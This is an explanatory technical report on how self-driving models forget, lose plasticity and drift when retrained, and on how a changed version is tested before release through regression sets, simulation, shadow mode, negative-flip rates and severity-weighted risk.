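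Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on scrambled images of handwritten digits and on sets of ten Atari games. A network with ordinary training never learned to play more than one game, whereas a network with EWC learned several. Penalising changes to all parameters equally protected the first digit task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second properly.

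A vehicle that gets regular updates needs protection over a long series of tasks, where EWC is less well supported. The review *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the original paper derived the penalty only for two tasks, and that its suitability for more is disputed. In the microcontroller experiment, forgetting was still 76.8% with EWC.

Gradient projection, a related remedy, removes the part of each training step that lies along directions stored from earlier tasks. The bag's gradient is (0.7, 0), and the pedestrian's direction is (1, 1). Removing the part along that direction leaves (0.35, −0.35), so a full step gives *w* = (0.35, 0.65). The pedestrian still scores exactly 1.0, the bag scores 0.35, and more steps move *w* towards (0, 1). The drawback is that the model can no longer learn along any protected direction. With two parameters,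 protecting a second case with a different direction would leave the model unable to learn anything more.

### Separate modules and frozen layers

Engineers can also freeze the old parameters and train new ones in a separate module. Freezing parameters without adding new ones limits what a network can learn. In the example, the bag's score depends only on *w*₁, so training could not correct that score if *w*₁ were frozen. The module's new parameters avoid this problem, and switching the module off restores the old behaviour exactly.

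The software then has to choose the right module for each scene. If one set of parameters handles bags and another handles people, a pedestrian sent to the bag module scores 0.3. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) uses separate models for different environmental conditions to label the parts of a camera image. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) studies forgetting in driving models built on vision-language models, which train on images and text. It reports that low-rank adapters, a common type of small add-on module, did poorly at adapting these generally trained models to driving. Its proposed method uses cues such as visibility and traffic density to send each scene to one of several specialised driving modules.

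Engineers have to tune how often the software uses an add-on module instead of the general model. In *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained add-on modules on the hardest 1% of cases and left the general model frozen. The software fell back on the general model when it had low confidence that a scene belonged to the modules. The combined driving score was highest, at 91.6 out of 100, when the software fell back in half of the scenes. It was 90.1 when the software almost always used the modules and 90.3 when it fell back in 83% of scenes.

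### When a network stops learning

A network can also lose its ability to learn new cases, which Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) call loss of plasticity in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They gave a network 2,000 tasks in sequence, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images and tested it on 200 new ones. They never returned to earlier tasks, so forgetting could not lower the score. Accuracy still fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about what a simple linear model achieves.

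Forgetting and loss of plasticity are independent failures. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) proves that linear models do not lose plasticity. The two-parameter braking model is linear, so it could go on learning indefinitely, even though it forgot the pedestrian in one training step.

If a vehicle's network lost plasticity, engineers would train it on the new incident as usual, but its error on that incident would barely fall. Dohare and colleagues found that two standard tools, the Adam training method and dropout, made the problem worse. Penalising large weights reduced it, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. Their own method, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a small fraction of the network's least-used units to fresh random values, and it appeared to maintain plasticity indefinitely. In driving software, these resets could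 erase a unit that matters only for a rare hazard, because such a unit may look little used.

Offline retraining can avoid this problem simply by training a new network from scratch on all the data, which Dohare and colleagues describe as the most common practice. A car that learned online after each of two trips a day would reach 2,000 updates in under three years, and its network would never be retrained from scratch unless someone arranged it.

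### Experiments on driving models

Five experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured what happens when driving models train in stages. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each ran one. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *MindDrive* (2025) and *H2C* (2025) report the other three. Several use nuPlan, a public collection of real driving logs with a simulator.

| Experiment | Model and data | Order of training | Baseline | Safety outcome |
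|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Two planners; nuPlan logs | Seven groups of scenes, in three orders | The version in service | Pass or fail in simulation; an at-fault collision is a fail |
| Gong and colleagues | One planner; nuPlan scenes | Five rounds on its own simulated mistakes | The original model, and training without replay | Simulated collision score |
| Liu and colleagues | Models that plan from sensor data; real logs and a simulator | General training, then hard cases | The general model, full fine-tuning and EWC | Simulated collision and infraction scores |
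| *MindDrive* | A vision-language-action model; simulator | Repeated rounds of trial and error | The same model after fewer rounds | Driving score and success rate in simulation |
| *H2C* | A model that predicts road users' paths | A sequence of prediction tasks | The model just after the first task | None; prediction errors only |

The experiment by Li and colleagues is the closest to a series of fleet updates. They treated two trained planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, as the versions in service and updated each on the seven groups one after another. They ran the old and new versions through 56 simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. To pass, a planner had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the road, travel in the right direction and make some progress. Before the updates, PlanTF passed 32 scenes and Diffusion Planner passed 48. The table shows how many passes the updates turned into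 failures and how many failures they fixed, for the main order of training.

| Method of updating | PlanTF: lost / gained | Diffusion Planner: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|
| Train all parameters | 19 / 4 | 14 / 3 |
| Train small adapters, freeze the rest | 12 / 4 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 9 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | 9 / 3 | 1 / 3 |

Training only Diffusion Planner's adapters and freezing the rest of the network did not protect its older behaviour. The model lost twice as many passes as when all its parameters were trained. All scenes went through the same adapters, so a change made for one group of scenes affected the others. Replay and gradient projection prevented nearly all of the loss.

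None of the 24 runs in the core experiment measurably improved on the version in service. Li and colleagues tested eight final versions on a larger set of 630 scenes, and all eight scored below the version in service, including the two that had matched it on the small set. Training on all seven groups at once, shuffled together, recovered much of the loss. For PlanTF with all parameters trained, this gave a driving score of 0.480 instead of 0.258, compared with 0.528 for the version in service. Training on the groups in sequence therefore explains much of the damage, but not why so much additional data brought no improvement.

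One likely reason is that the planners were trained to match the recorded paths of human drivers, and matching a path more closely does not guarantee better driving. In six of 12 runs, PlanTF matched the recorded paths more closely than the version in service did, but its driving score in simulation was lower in all 12. A team that tracked only the usual measure of forgetting would have missed this loss. That measure compares the model's final score on each group with its score just after it learned that group, and the average difference was only −0.007. But the model was already worse than the version in service at that earlier point, by 0.130 on average.

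For Diffusion Planner, training on one group, named "stationary in traffic", caused most of the damage. When that group came last, the adapter-only version finished with the 28 lost passes shown in the table. When it came earlier, the next update largely undid the harm. A model's final score can therefore depend on which update came last. It is unclear which scenes were responsible, because only 4% of the group's training samples are labelled "stationary in traffic".

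The experiment used 56 scenes, so it could not reliably detect changes in the driving score smaller than about 0.14 to 0.17. Li and colleagues also left out a common technique that averages a model's weights during training, and they acknowledge that this may have contributed to the collapse.

Gong and colleagues had much better results from training on mistakes. They ran a planner in simulation, collected the moments before collisions and other risky situations, and searched a library of 4,096 paths for a better choice at each moment. They discarded moments with no valid path. They then trained the planner on the corrections and replayed earlier ones. After five rounds, its score on 272 difficult scenes had risen from 60.67 to 83.52 out of 100. Its collision score, where higher is safer, had risen from 75.55 to 93.20.

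One comparison helps to reconcile this result with the findings of Li and colleagues, which it seems to contradict. When Gong and colleagues trained the same planner on recorded human driving in the same scenes, its score rose only from 60.67 to 60.79. The larger gain came from corrections to situations that the planner's own driving had caused, which recordings of good drivers don't contain.

Without replay and the other measures against forgetting, the score reached 79.51 in the fourth round and fell to 76.17 in the fifth, a drop that Gong and colleagues attribute to forgetting. In the full version, the collision score rose by almost 16 points in the first round, but the score for making progress fell from 94.81 to 74.68, so the planner was avoiding collisions partly by making less progress. Later rounds restored most of the progress.

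However, the planner was tested on the same 272 scenes it trained on. The results show that it learned to handle those scenes and kept earlier corrections to them, but not whether it could still handle ordinary driving outside the set. If training on a plastic-bag incident made the planner forget how to respond to pedestrians, the failure would appear in that ordinary driving.

Liu and colleagues tested retention more directly. Their method forgot 41% fewer cases than training the full model by trial and error. EWC preserved general driving well but left the largest share of hard cases unsolved, the same compromise as a large λ in the bag example. On real driving logs, the add-on modules raised the collision score slightly, from 98.1 to 99.0. In simulated hard scenes, the safety results were mixed. In one set of scenes, the modules raised the share of routes completed by VAD, an older model,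 from 58% to 85%, but its score for avoiding infractions fell from 0.769 to 0.477. Some of that fall may be because a car that gets further has more chances to break a rule.

Too much training can do harm even with a good method. *MindDrive* reports that its model did best after two rounds of trial and error in a simulator. With more rounds, its success rate fell from 55.09% to 45.12%, which the paper attributes to forgetting, much as a second half-size step lost the pedestrian. The paper calls the method "online" because the model drives in the simulator during training, but no vehicle on the road changes, so this is still offline retraining. *H2C* found a similar loss in a prediction model with no protection against forgetting, whose miss rate on its first task was 28.76% higher after it had learned two more. The experiment did not connect the model to a planner, so it does not show whether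 the missed predictions would lead to collisions.

All five experiments changed models away from the road, so they are only indirect evidence about online learning. A vehicle that learns online also can't choose the order of its training data. In one of the orders that Li and colleagues tried, Diffusion Planner with adapters alone finished almost level with the replay version. But a vehicle learning online would have been driving with the adapter-only model midway through training, when its planned paths were off by 12.59 metres on average, against 4.09 metres at worst with replay. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, propose checking a learning system against a fixed test set during operation to catch forgetting, though they tried their framework only on images of rotated digits.

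## How changing roads and the fleet's own actions distort the data

A model can get worse even if its parameters stay fixed, because the roads change. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes retraining on newer data as the standard response. But retraining helps only if the new data resembles future driving, and a fleet's own driving partly determines the data it collects.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

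Let *x* be the sensor input, *y* the correct response or the outcome, and *p*(*y*|*x*) the probability of *y* given *x*. A label is the value of *y* attached to a recorded example. The notation in the table follows *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025).

| What changes | Notation | Driving example | Detectable without labels? |
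|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | *p*(*x*) changes, *p*(*y*\|*x*) does not | A model trained on daytime images drives at night, when a pedestrian still calls for braking | Yes, by comparing new inputs with the training inputs |
| The frequency of outcomes (label shift) | *p*(*y*) changes, *p*(*x*\|*y*) does not | Term starts, and more of the children at the kerb step into the road, though those who do look the same as before | Only indirectly, under an assumption |
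| The correct response (concept shift) | *p*(*y*\|*x*) changes, *p*(*x*) does not | A city bans right turns on red without putting up signs | No, because the inputs look the same |

Label shift can be detected indirectly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model flags 90% of the children who are about to step out and 5% of those who are not. If 1% of children step out during the holidays, the model flags 5.85% of all children. If that figure later rises to 9.25% and the model's two flagging rates have not changed, then 5% of children must now be stepping out. But fog that raised the rate of false flags from 5% to 8.4% would produce the same 9.25% without a change in the children's behaviour.

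The shift matters most for ambiguous inputs. Suppose a certain posture is ten times as common among children who step out as among those who don't. A child in that posture would step out 9% of the time during the holidays and 34% of the time during term. A model trained only on holiday data would estimate 9% during term too.

When concept shift occurs, someone usually has to supply the new answer, such as an engineer who reads the new traffic rule. Predictions about where other road users will go are an exception. A few seconds later, the vehicle's sensors show where they went, so the vehicle can detect a drop in accuracy without human labelling.

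Real changes often combine several kinds of shift. Hodge and colleagues list importing a car designed for US roads to the UK as a covariate shift, because the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ. But British traffic also keeps left, so the correct response to an empty two-lane road changes too. A check that only compares inputs could detect the unfamiliar vehicles but miss the change in the correct response, which is more dangerous.

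### How much driving suffers

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, measured how changes in driving conditions affect performance. They trained small driving models in one set of conditions, such as a dry rural road on a summer day, then tested them in a simulator built from real recordings, changing one, two or three of five factors. Among the single changes, moving from rural to urban roads and moving from day to night each cut performance by about 31%. Changing the other road users cut it by about 10%, and moderate rain by about 7%.

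The effect of combined changes was not the sum of their separate effects. Some pairs partly offset each other, while changing season and time of day together was especially harmful. A company therefore can't work out how its vehicle will drive on a snowy night from separate tests in snow and in darkness.

Models that used features from a large pretrained vision model performed much better. Their success rates stayed above 85% after three simultaneous changes, while all the others fell below 50%. The best one averaged 88.5% but needed more than two seconds per decision, which is far too slow for driving. Another averaged 86.4% and took roughly 70 milliseconds per decision.

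Ordinary hazards can also be a shift if the training data or the tests contain too few of them. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) added 100 simulated scenarios with work zones, jaywalking pedestrians and road users hidden from view. One leading driving model scored 39.95 on them, compared with 94.70 on the established benchmark, and another scored 41.00, compared with 85.07. The failures included running red lights and braking late or not at all for pedestrians. Sahu and colleagues chose challenging scenarios, so the new scores don't estimate average driving performance. The results do show that a model can score well on an established benchmark and still respond poorly to hazards that are common on real roads.

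### Why recent data can erase winter

A learner that favours recent data can lose a seasonal skill even if every label is correct. Suppose it halves the weight of each recording every 30 days, and snow covers the road on a fifth of drives from December to February. Snow makes up about 5% of a year's driving, but by 1 December the previous winter's snow makes up only about 0.03% of the weighted data. A model could respond wrongly to every snow scene and still score 99.97% on that data.

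This differs from catastrophic forgetting, because a network trained from scratch on the same weighted data would also lack the skill. Rare events can drop out of the data in a similar way. If a child runs into the road once every 100,000 km on average and the learner keeps only its last 10,000 km, its data will contain no such event about 90% of the time.

Engineers can prevent this if they choose training data by condition as well as date, for example by reserving 5% of every training set for snow. That is easy in offline retraining, but a vehicle that learns online would need to store last winter's examples on board. Training on several environments instead of one also helps. In Mallak and Maalouf's experiments, it raised success on unfamiliar urban roads from 60.6% to 70.1%, with a small drop in familiar conditions. They also found that targeted exposure to hard conditions could substitute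 for more data.

### How a fleet shapes its own data

A vehicle that avoids a manoeuvre stops collecting data on it. Suppose an unprotected left turn, which crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow, leads to an incident 1% of the time, and the company tolerates a rate of up to 2%. Each vehicle learns alone and reviews its first 20 turns. About 18% of the vehicles will have had at least one incident. Their measured rate is therefore 5% or more, so they stop making the turn and never gather the data that would show they had been unlucky. The others keep turning, and their estimates gradually approach 1%. Overestimates of danger therefore persist, while underestimates are corrected only through further incidents.

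Pooling data across the fleet makes such bad luck less likely, but if the whole fleet stops a kind of driving, it gathers no new data on it. Waymo sensibly withdrew from freeways after its vehicles entered closed lanes, but while the withdrawal lasts, the company has to study freeway driving through simulation, old recordings or test drivers.

Drivers' interventions also give a distorted record of danger, because people intervene for comfort and out of caution as well. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 approaches to a junction are dangerous and drivers intervene in 90 of them. If they also intervene in 2% of the harmless approaches, they add 1,998 interventions. Only about 4% of the recorded interventions then happen in dangerous approaches, so a model trained to minimise interventions would mostly learn to suit drivers' preferences. The ten dangerous approaches without an intervention would be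 recorded as good driving.

The meaning of an intervention can also change over time. Drivers who come to trust the system may watch the road less and intervene less, and the falling count will look like an improvement in the software. Asking drivers why they intervened helps only if they answer carefully, and many Tesla owners reportedly did not.

Other road users may adapt as well. If robotaxis always yield, drivers can cut in front of them at little risk, and more drivers may start to do so. The next training set will then contain more cutting in, partly because of how the previous software version drove.

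### What retraining can converge to

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a mathematical framework for models that change the data on which they are later judged. Let *D*(*θ*) be the distribution of data that appears when a model with parameters *θ* is in use, and let ℓ(*z*; *θ*) be the model's loss on an example *z*. Repeated retraining chooses each new model to fit the data that the last one produced:

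*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; *θ*) over data *z* from *D*(*θ*ₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from its deployment returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each model is evaluated on the data that results from its own deployment.

The cutting-in example shows the difference. Suppose a model predicts that a share *θ* of drivers will cut in, and the vehicle leaves more room when the prediction is higher. More drivers cut in when there is more room, so the actual share is 0.1 + *εθ*, where *ε* measures how strongly drivers respond. Take *ε* = 0.5 and a first model that predicts 10%. When that model is used, 15% of drivers cut in. The retrained model therefore predicts 15%, and the actual share rises to 17.5%. With further retraining, the predictions approach 20%. A model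 that predicts 20% is stable because the actual share is then also 20%.

But the stable model is not optimal. Its average squared-error loss is 0.16. A model that predicted no cutting in would have a loss of only 0.10, because the vehicle would leave no extra room and only 10% of drivers would cut in. Those drivers, however, would be squeezing into a gap with no extra room. A stable or optimal model can therefore still be unsafe if the loss does not measure safety.

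If drivers respond more strongly, with *ε* = 1.2, the predictions rise from 10% to 22%, 36% and 54%, until the model predicts that everyone will cut in. By the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, retraining converges to a unique stable model if *ε* < *γ*/*β*, where *γ* is the minimum curvature of the loss and *β* limits how fast its slope can change. Here both are 2, so *ε* must be below 1. The loss must also be smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that convergence is no longer guaranteed if any of these conditions fails. The loss of a deep network is not bowl-shaped in its parameters, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence for a typical driving model.

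Sometimes no stable model exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an example from the 2020 paper that is easy to adapt to driving. Suppose a model estimates the chance of a near miss at a blind driveway, and the vehicle slows down if the estimate is above one half. Suppose also that a near miss happens every time the vehicle doesn't slow, and only then. If one version of the model predicts 1, the vehicle slows and records no near misses, so the next version predicts 0. The vehicle then drives past at full speed and records a near miss every time, so the following version predicts 1 again, and the predictions alternate forever even though every label is correct.

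Farina and Perdomo prove that a mixture of model versions can be stable no matter how the model changes the data. The system picks a version at random each time, and the versions must come from a learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Training each version on all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest, is one such method here. The predictions then settle around one half, but the vehicle slows under one version and not under the next. Picking versions at random therefore means slowing on about half of its passes, which few safety engineers would accept at a blind driveway.

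Engineers could solve this problem by using how often a car emerges from the driveway as the label, instead of how often a near miss follows. Slowing down would then no longer change what the next version learns.

### Faulty feedback and shared errors

Feedback can also be wrong from the start. A misaligned camera can cause the system to record pedestrians in the wrong lane, a clock error can match a braking command to the wrong scene, and an automatic labelling model can pass its mistakes on to every model trained on its labels. People can also corrupt feedback deliberately by filing false reports or staging scenes in front of cameras. In fleet-shared learning, an attacker who controls a vehicle can send the server a false adjustment.

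Averaging the vehicles' adjustments gives weak protection against an attacker. If 999 vehicles each send an adjustment of +0.01 and one sends −50, the average is −0.04, so one vehicle has reversed the direction of the update. The median would still be +0.01. But if only ten vehicles met snow, their valid adjustments would have as little effect on the median as the attacker's. A server that rejects unusual adjustments therefore needs another way to learn about rare conditions, such as having engineers examine what it rejected.

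A shared update copies any error it contains to every vehicle that installs it. Human drivers make different mistakes, but vehicles with the same parameters tend to fail in the same way in the same scene. Suppose an update contains a fault that appears in a scene each vehicle meets about once in 1,000 days. A trial with ten vehicles for 30 days has only a 26% chance of meeting that scene, while a fleet of 4,000 would meet it about four times a day. Two vehicles from the same fleet could also make the same wrong assumption about each other at a junction. Online learning done separately in each vehicle avoids these shared failures, but each vehicle can then develop its own faults.

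### Out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection checks whether an input differs from the training data. Ullrich and colleagues describe it as a way to monitor the assumptions built into that data. If an assumption fails, engineers can restrict the system's use until the assumption holds again, or change the method. Ullrich and colleagues also caution that it is still unclear how particular shifts affect safety.

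*Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the anomaly detector PixOOD for vehicle hardware. PixOOD divides a camera image into small patches, compares each with stored examples of 19 familiar classes, and calculates how typical the patch would be of each class. A patch gets a high anomaly score if it is atypical of even the best-matching class. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more anomalies.

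Researchers often report the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels. On 1,203 images of small obstacles on roads, the more accurate version of PixOOD had a false alarm rate of 1.81% under the standard test, which counts only pixels within the road region. When de Martino and colleagues counted the whole image, the rate rose to 70.49%, or about 1.5 million pixels per image. *LARAD* (2026) reports 2.51% for another detector, on a benchmark that also excludes everything outside the road region. The adapted PixOOD processes up to 75 images per second on an embedded computer, but at a much lower resolution than in the accuracy test.

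A detector can also miss inputs that the model handles badly. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare traffic sign that is within the ODD but appears in too few training images for the model to learn it. Unfamiliar objects that share a texture or shape with familiar ones are also hard to detect. Hodge and colleagues cite an experiment with 20 detection methods in which bad labels made detection worse, and many of the methods could not tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones that the model had misclassified.

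An input can be unlike anything in the training data and still need no response, such as a carnival float parked behind a fence. Familiar inputs can also be dangerous. A child stepping off a kerb is a common sight, but the vehicle must respond immediately. Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that treat "out of distribution" as a synonym for "unsafe".

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compared three standard out-of-distribution (OOD) methods with a monitor trained on examples of an object detector's own failures. The detector found 64.3% of the people in a set of ordinary photographs. Each monitor then rejected photographs in which the detector might have missed someone, with its false alarm rate set to 5%. In the photographs that remained, the detector found only 65.1% to 65.5% of the people with the OOD methods, but 84.5% with the monitor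 trained on failures.

In photographs with rain, snow or fog, the failure-trained monitor raised the share of people found only slightly, from 66.1% to 71.4%, and the best of the three out-of-distribution (OOD) methods reached 68.3%. The failure-trained monitor had the advantage of learning from labelled failures, which the OOD methods did not. The photographs were not driving data, but the experiment still shows that a monitor designed to detect novelty can be poor at detecting when people have been missed.

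Another approach is to monitor the vehicle's prediction errors. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared where a model expected road users to go with where they went. Their method builds on a running total called CUSUM:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ln[*g*(*e*ₜ)/*f*(*e*ₜ)])

Here *e*ₜ is the latest prediction error, *f* is the distribution of errors in familiar conditions and *g* is the distribution after a shift. Errors that fit *g* better than *f* raise the total, and the alarm sounds when the total crosses a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay in detecting a shift.

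Guo and Su found that prediction errors in familiar traffic fall into a low and a high group, so they estimated which group applied at each moment and adjusted the calculation accordingly. In simulated runs where each group tended to persist, this cut the worst-case average detection delay from 18.7 time steps with ordinary CUSUM to 11.2. The average time between false alarms rose from about 1,200 to 2,240 steps, but if a step lasted half a second, there would still be a false alarm roughly every 19 minutes. When the method had no information about the coming shift, detection took 12.4 steps instead of 8.2. They created the shifts by altering recorded paths to cause large prediction errors, so natural changes may be harder to detect. The method can also measure an error only after the predicted movement has happened, which may be too late to prevent a collision.

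An out-of-distribution alarm can prompt a vehicle to slow down or hand over control, but it does not supply the correct response for a learner to copy. If the vehicle and the detector both learn online from the flagged inputs, those inputs will become familiar and the alarm will stop, even though nobody has checked whether the vehicle now responds to them correctly.

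## Testing a changed version before release

Retraining can break behaviour that used to work, and distorted data can hide the damage. A company therefore has to test each new version as a whole before release. Offline retraining leaves time for this, and running the cheap tests first makes sense. If a version fails a late test and engineers change it, they have to restart from the first test.

### From impact analysis to fresh scenarios

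After retraining a version to stop for flood water, engineers begin with an impact analysis, which lists the functions, requirements, hazards and tests that the change could affect. Nouri and colleagues stress that safety depends on how components interact, so engineers have to analyse the whole system, including hardware, even when only the software changes. In hand-written code, engineers can trace a changed function to everything that uses it. Retraining may change every weight in a network, so tracing can't rule out effects on any behaviour that depends on that network. An impact analysis can also miss effects that nobody thought of, such as more rear-end collisions because the vehicle now brakes hard on wet roads.

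Next, engineers replay the original incident and vary the water's depth, the light, the approach speed and the traffic behind. They should include wet roads that the vehicle ought to drive through, because a model that stops for every reflection would pass a test that included only flooded roads. These tests cover only the known fault, so a version can pass them all and still no longer yield to cyclists.

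A fixed regression set is a stored collection of scenarios from past incidents and ordinary driving. Engineers test every version on the same set so they can compare two versions case by case. Its main limit is its size. If a version passes 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios, its true failure rate on such scenarios could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A set built mostly from past incidents is not a random sample, so passing it doesn't establish even that upper limit for ordinary driving.

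Repeated use makes a test set less informative, because engineers who see which scenarios fail will adjust the software until those scenarios pass. This is overfitting to the test set, and it can happen even if nobody looks at individual scenarios. Suppose a company trains 20 candidate versions, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and runs them all on the same 1,000 scenarios. The best candidate will, on average, fail about 3.7% of them by chance alone, but its failure rate on new scenarios will still be 5%. This assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, so the effect would be smaller for candidates that resemble each other.

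Engineers should test a changed version on scenarios that nobody has used for training or for choosing between candidates. Once they have acted on the results, those scenarios no longer provide an independent test, but they can join the regression set. Replacements should come from other drives and preferably other places, since two recordings made seconds apart show nearly the same scene. Even new scenarios will probably contain few rare events, and none that first appear after the recordings end.

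### Simulation, track tests and silent running

Many simulations move the other road users exactly as they moved in a recorded drive. This causes false collisions with following cars and can also hide real collisions. Suppose a recorded cyclist waited at the kerb because the old version passed at full speed. The new version slows down there, and a real cyclist might then decide to cross. The recorded cyclist still waits, so the new version passes the test. Recorded camera images are similarly limited because they show the road only from where the old version drove.

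Simulated road users that react avoid this problem, but the result depends on how realistically they react. Nouri and colleagues report that matching simulation to reality remains difficult, and that more precise simulation needs more computing per run, so fewer runs are possible. Large numbers of runs do not make up for a poor simulator. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, reported testing more than two million left turns in simulation before making one on a real road. Even if every simulated turn had succeeded, that would show only that the failure rate in simulated traffic was below about 1.5 per million turns.

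Track tests use the real vehicle, with its brakes and tyres, so engineers can check whether it slows down as the simulator predicts. But they are slow to set up, and a few dummies and test drivers cannot reproduce a busy street. In *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2020) therefore propose that the developer run most tests, largely in simulation, and rate each result as fail, acceptable, fair or good. An independent assessor then repeats some of them physically, choosing those with missing or implausible results and adding spot checks.

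Spot checks are better at finding widespread errors than isolated ones. If 50 of 1,000 reported results are wrong, 20 random checks have about a 64% chance of including at least one wrong result. If only one is wrong, the chance is 2%.

The last test before release is silent running, often called shadow mode. The new version receives live sensor data in vehicles that the released version is driving. It plans manoeuvres but cannot steer or brake, and engineers study the cases where the two versions' plans differ. This lets them test the new version in real traffic across a fleet without exposing anyone to its mistakes.

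If the silent version would have braked and the released version drove on, the next few seconds usually show whether braking was necessary. If the released version braked and the silent version would have driven on, nobody can observe what would have happened without braking. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe this problem for safety monitors in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. A safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary, so engineers have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on their model. Silent running is therefore weakest for a particularly dangerous kind of regression, in which the new version doesn't brake but the old one does.

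Silent testing also hides errors that build up. If the changed version would steer slightly too far left, the test never shows the vehicle drifting out of its lane, because the released version keeps it centred.

The log has to show which kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad studied software that decides whether to intervene. They compared records that separate false alarms from missed hazards with records that show only that a failure occurred, and found that the less detailed records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when analysts try to use them cautiously.

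### Negative flips

Suppose the old version fails 500 of 10,000 test scenarios. The new version fixes 200 of those failures but fails 80 scenarios that the old one handled correctly. Total failures fall by 24%, from 500 to 380, despite the 80 new ones.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call such new failures negative flips, and the corrected cases positive flips. They measure regression with the negative flip rate:

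negative flip rate = (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases)

In the example, the rate is 80/10,000, or 0.8%. If the new version's 380 failures were spread randomly across all the scenarios, 361 of them (95%) would fall on scenarios that the old version handled correctly. The actual number is 80, which is 22% of 361.

Negative flips can occur without new training data. Yan and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with the same design and training images but different random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, yet they differed on 10.4% of them. If the flips split evenly, replacing one network with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images and correct as many, leaving the accuracy unchanged. A large improvement in accuracy doesn't prevent negative flips either. Moving from AlexNet, an early network,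 to the much more accurate ResNet-152 produced a negative flip rate of about 3%.

Engineers can train against flips. The method that Yan and colleagues propose, focal distillation, adds a penalty when the new model's output differs from the old model's, with extra weight on cases that the old model got right:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ (α + β × [1 if the old model was right, otherwise 0]) × (difference between outputs)

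Here λ sets the strength of the whole penalty, α applies to every case, and β applies only where the old model was right. With β = 0, the new model would also learn the old one's mistakes, including its behaviour in the incident that prompted the update. In one experiment, focal distillation cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. Combining the outputs of several networks lowered the flip rate to 1.70%, but required 187 million parameters instead of 12 million. These experiments used photographs, so they don't show how often a retrained driving system would lose a safe response.

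Simulated driving also produces false flips, because the same scenario can end differently from run to run. If a scenario fails in 10% of runs under both versions, running each version once will produce a negative flip, where the old version passes and the new one fails, 9% of the time. Engineers therefore need to repeat a scenario several times before they count a flip as real.

A new version can also give the same answers as the old one on ordinary inputs but be easier to fool. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes negative flips in robustness, where the old model handled a manipulated input correctly and the new one doesn't. A regression set would miss these flips unless it included manipulated recordings, such as ones of stop signs with stickers on them.

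### Weighing failures by severity and exposure

Counting failures gives a hesitant start the same weight as a collision with a pedestrian. Engineers can instead multiply each failure's severity by its exposure, meaning how often vehicles meet the situation. The table shows this calculation for the 200 fixed and 80 broken scenarios, using invented numbers.

| Change | Scenarios | Encounters with each per million miles | Harm per failure | Change in harm per million miles |
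|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: vehicle waits too long at a junction | 200 | 10 | 1 | −2,000 |
| Broken: vehicle waits too long at a junction | 78 | 10 | 1 | +780 |
| Broken: vehicle fails to yield to a pedestrian | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | +2,000 |

Weighted harm rises by 780, even though there are 120 fewer failures. But if vehicles met each pedestrian scenario only once in ten million miles, the contribution from pedestrian scenarios would drop from 2,000 to 200, and weighted harm would fall by 1,020 instead. The decision therefore depends on how often a rare event happens, which is hard to measure, and on a severity scale that somebody has to choose.

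Even an accurate total may not show who bears the risk. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) warn that risk can move from some people to others while the net figure falls. In the example, passengers get smoother trips and pedestrians face a new danger. To guard against this, a company can refuse to release a version with any new failure that could seriously injure someone, whatever the total. This rule blocks some versions that would have reduced harm overall, but those 80 cases give engineers a list of specific problems to fix before they try again.

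### What failure-free miles can show

Road driving seems to offer the most direct evidence, but serious events are so rare that it takes an enormous distance. Suppose that events happen independently at a constant rate per mile. The probability of driving a distance *d* without one is then e^(−rate × *d*). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than a chosen value, a vehicle has to drive far enough that this probability would be only 5% at that value:

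*d* = −ln(0.05)/rate ≈ 3/rate

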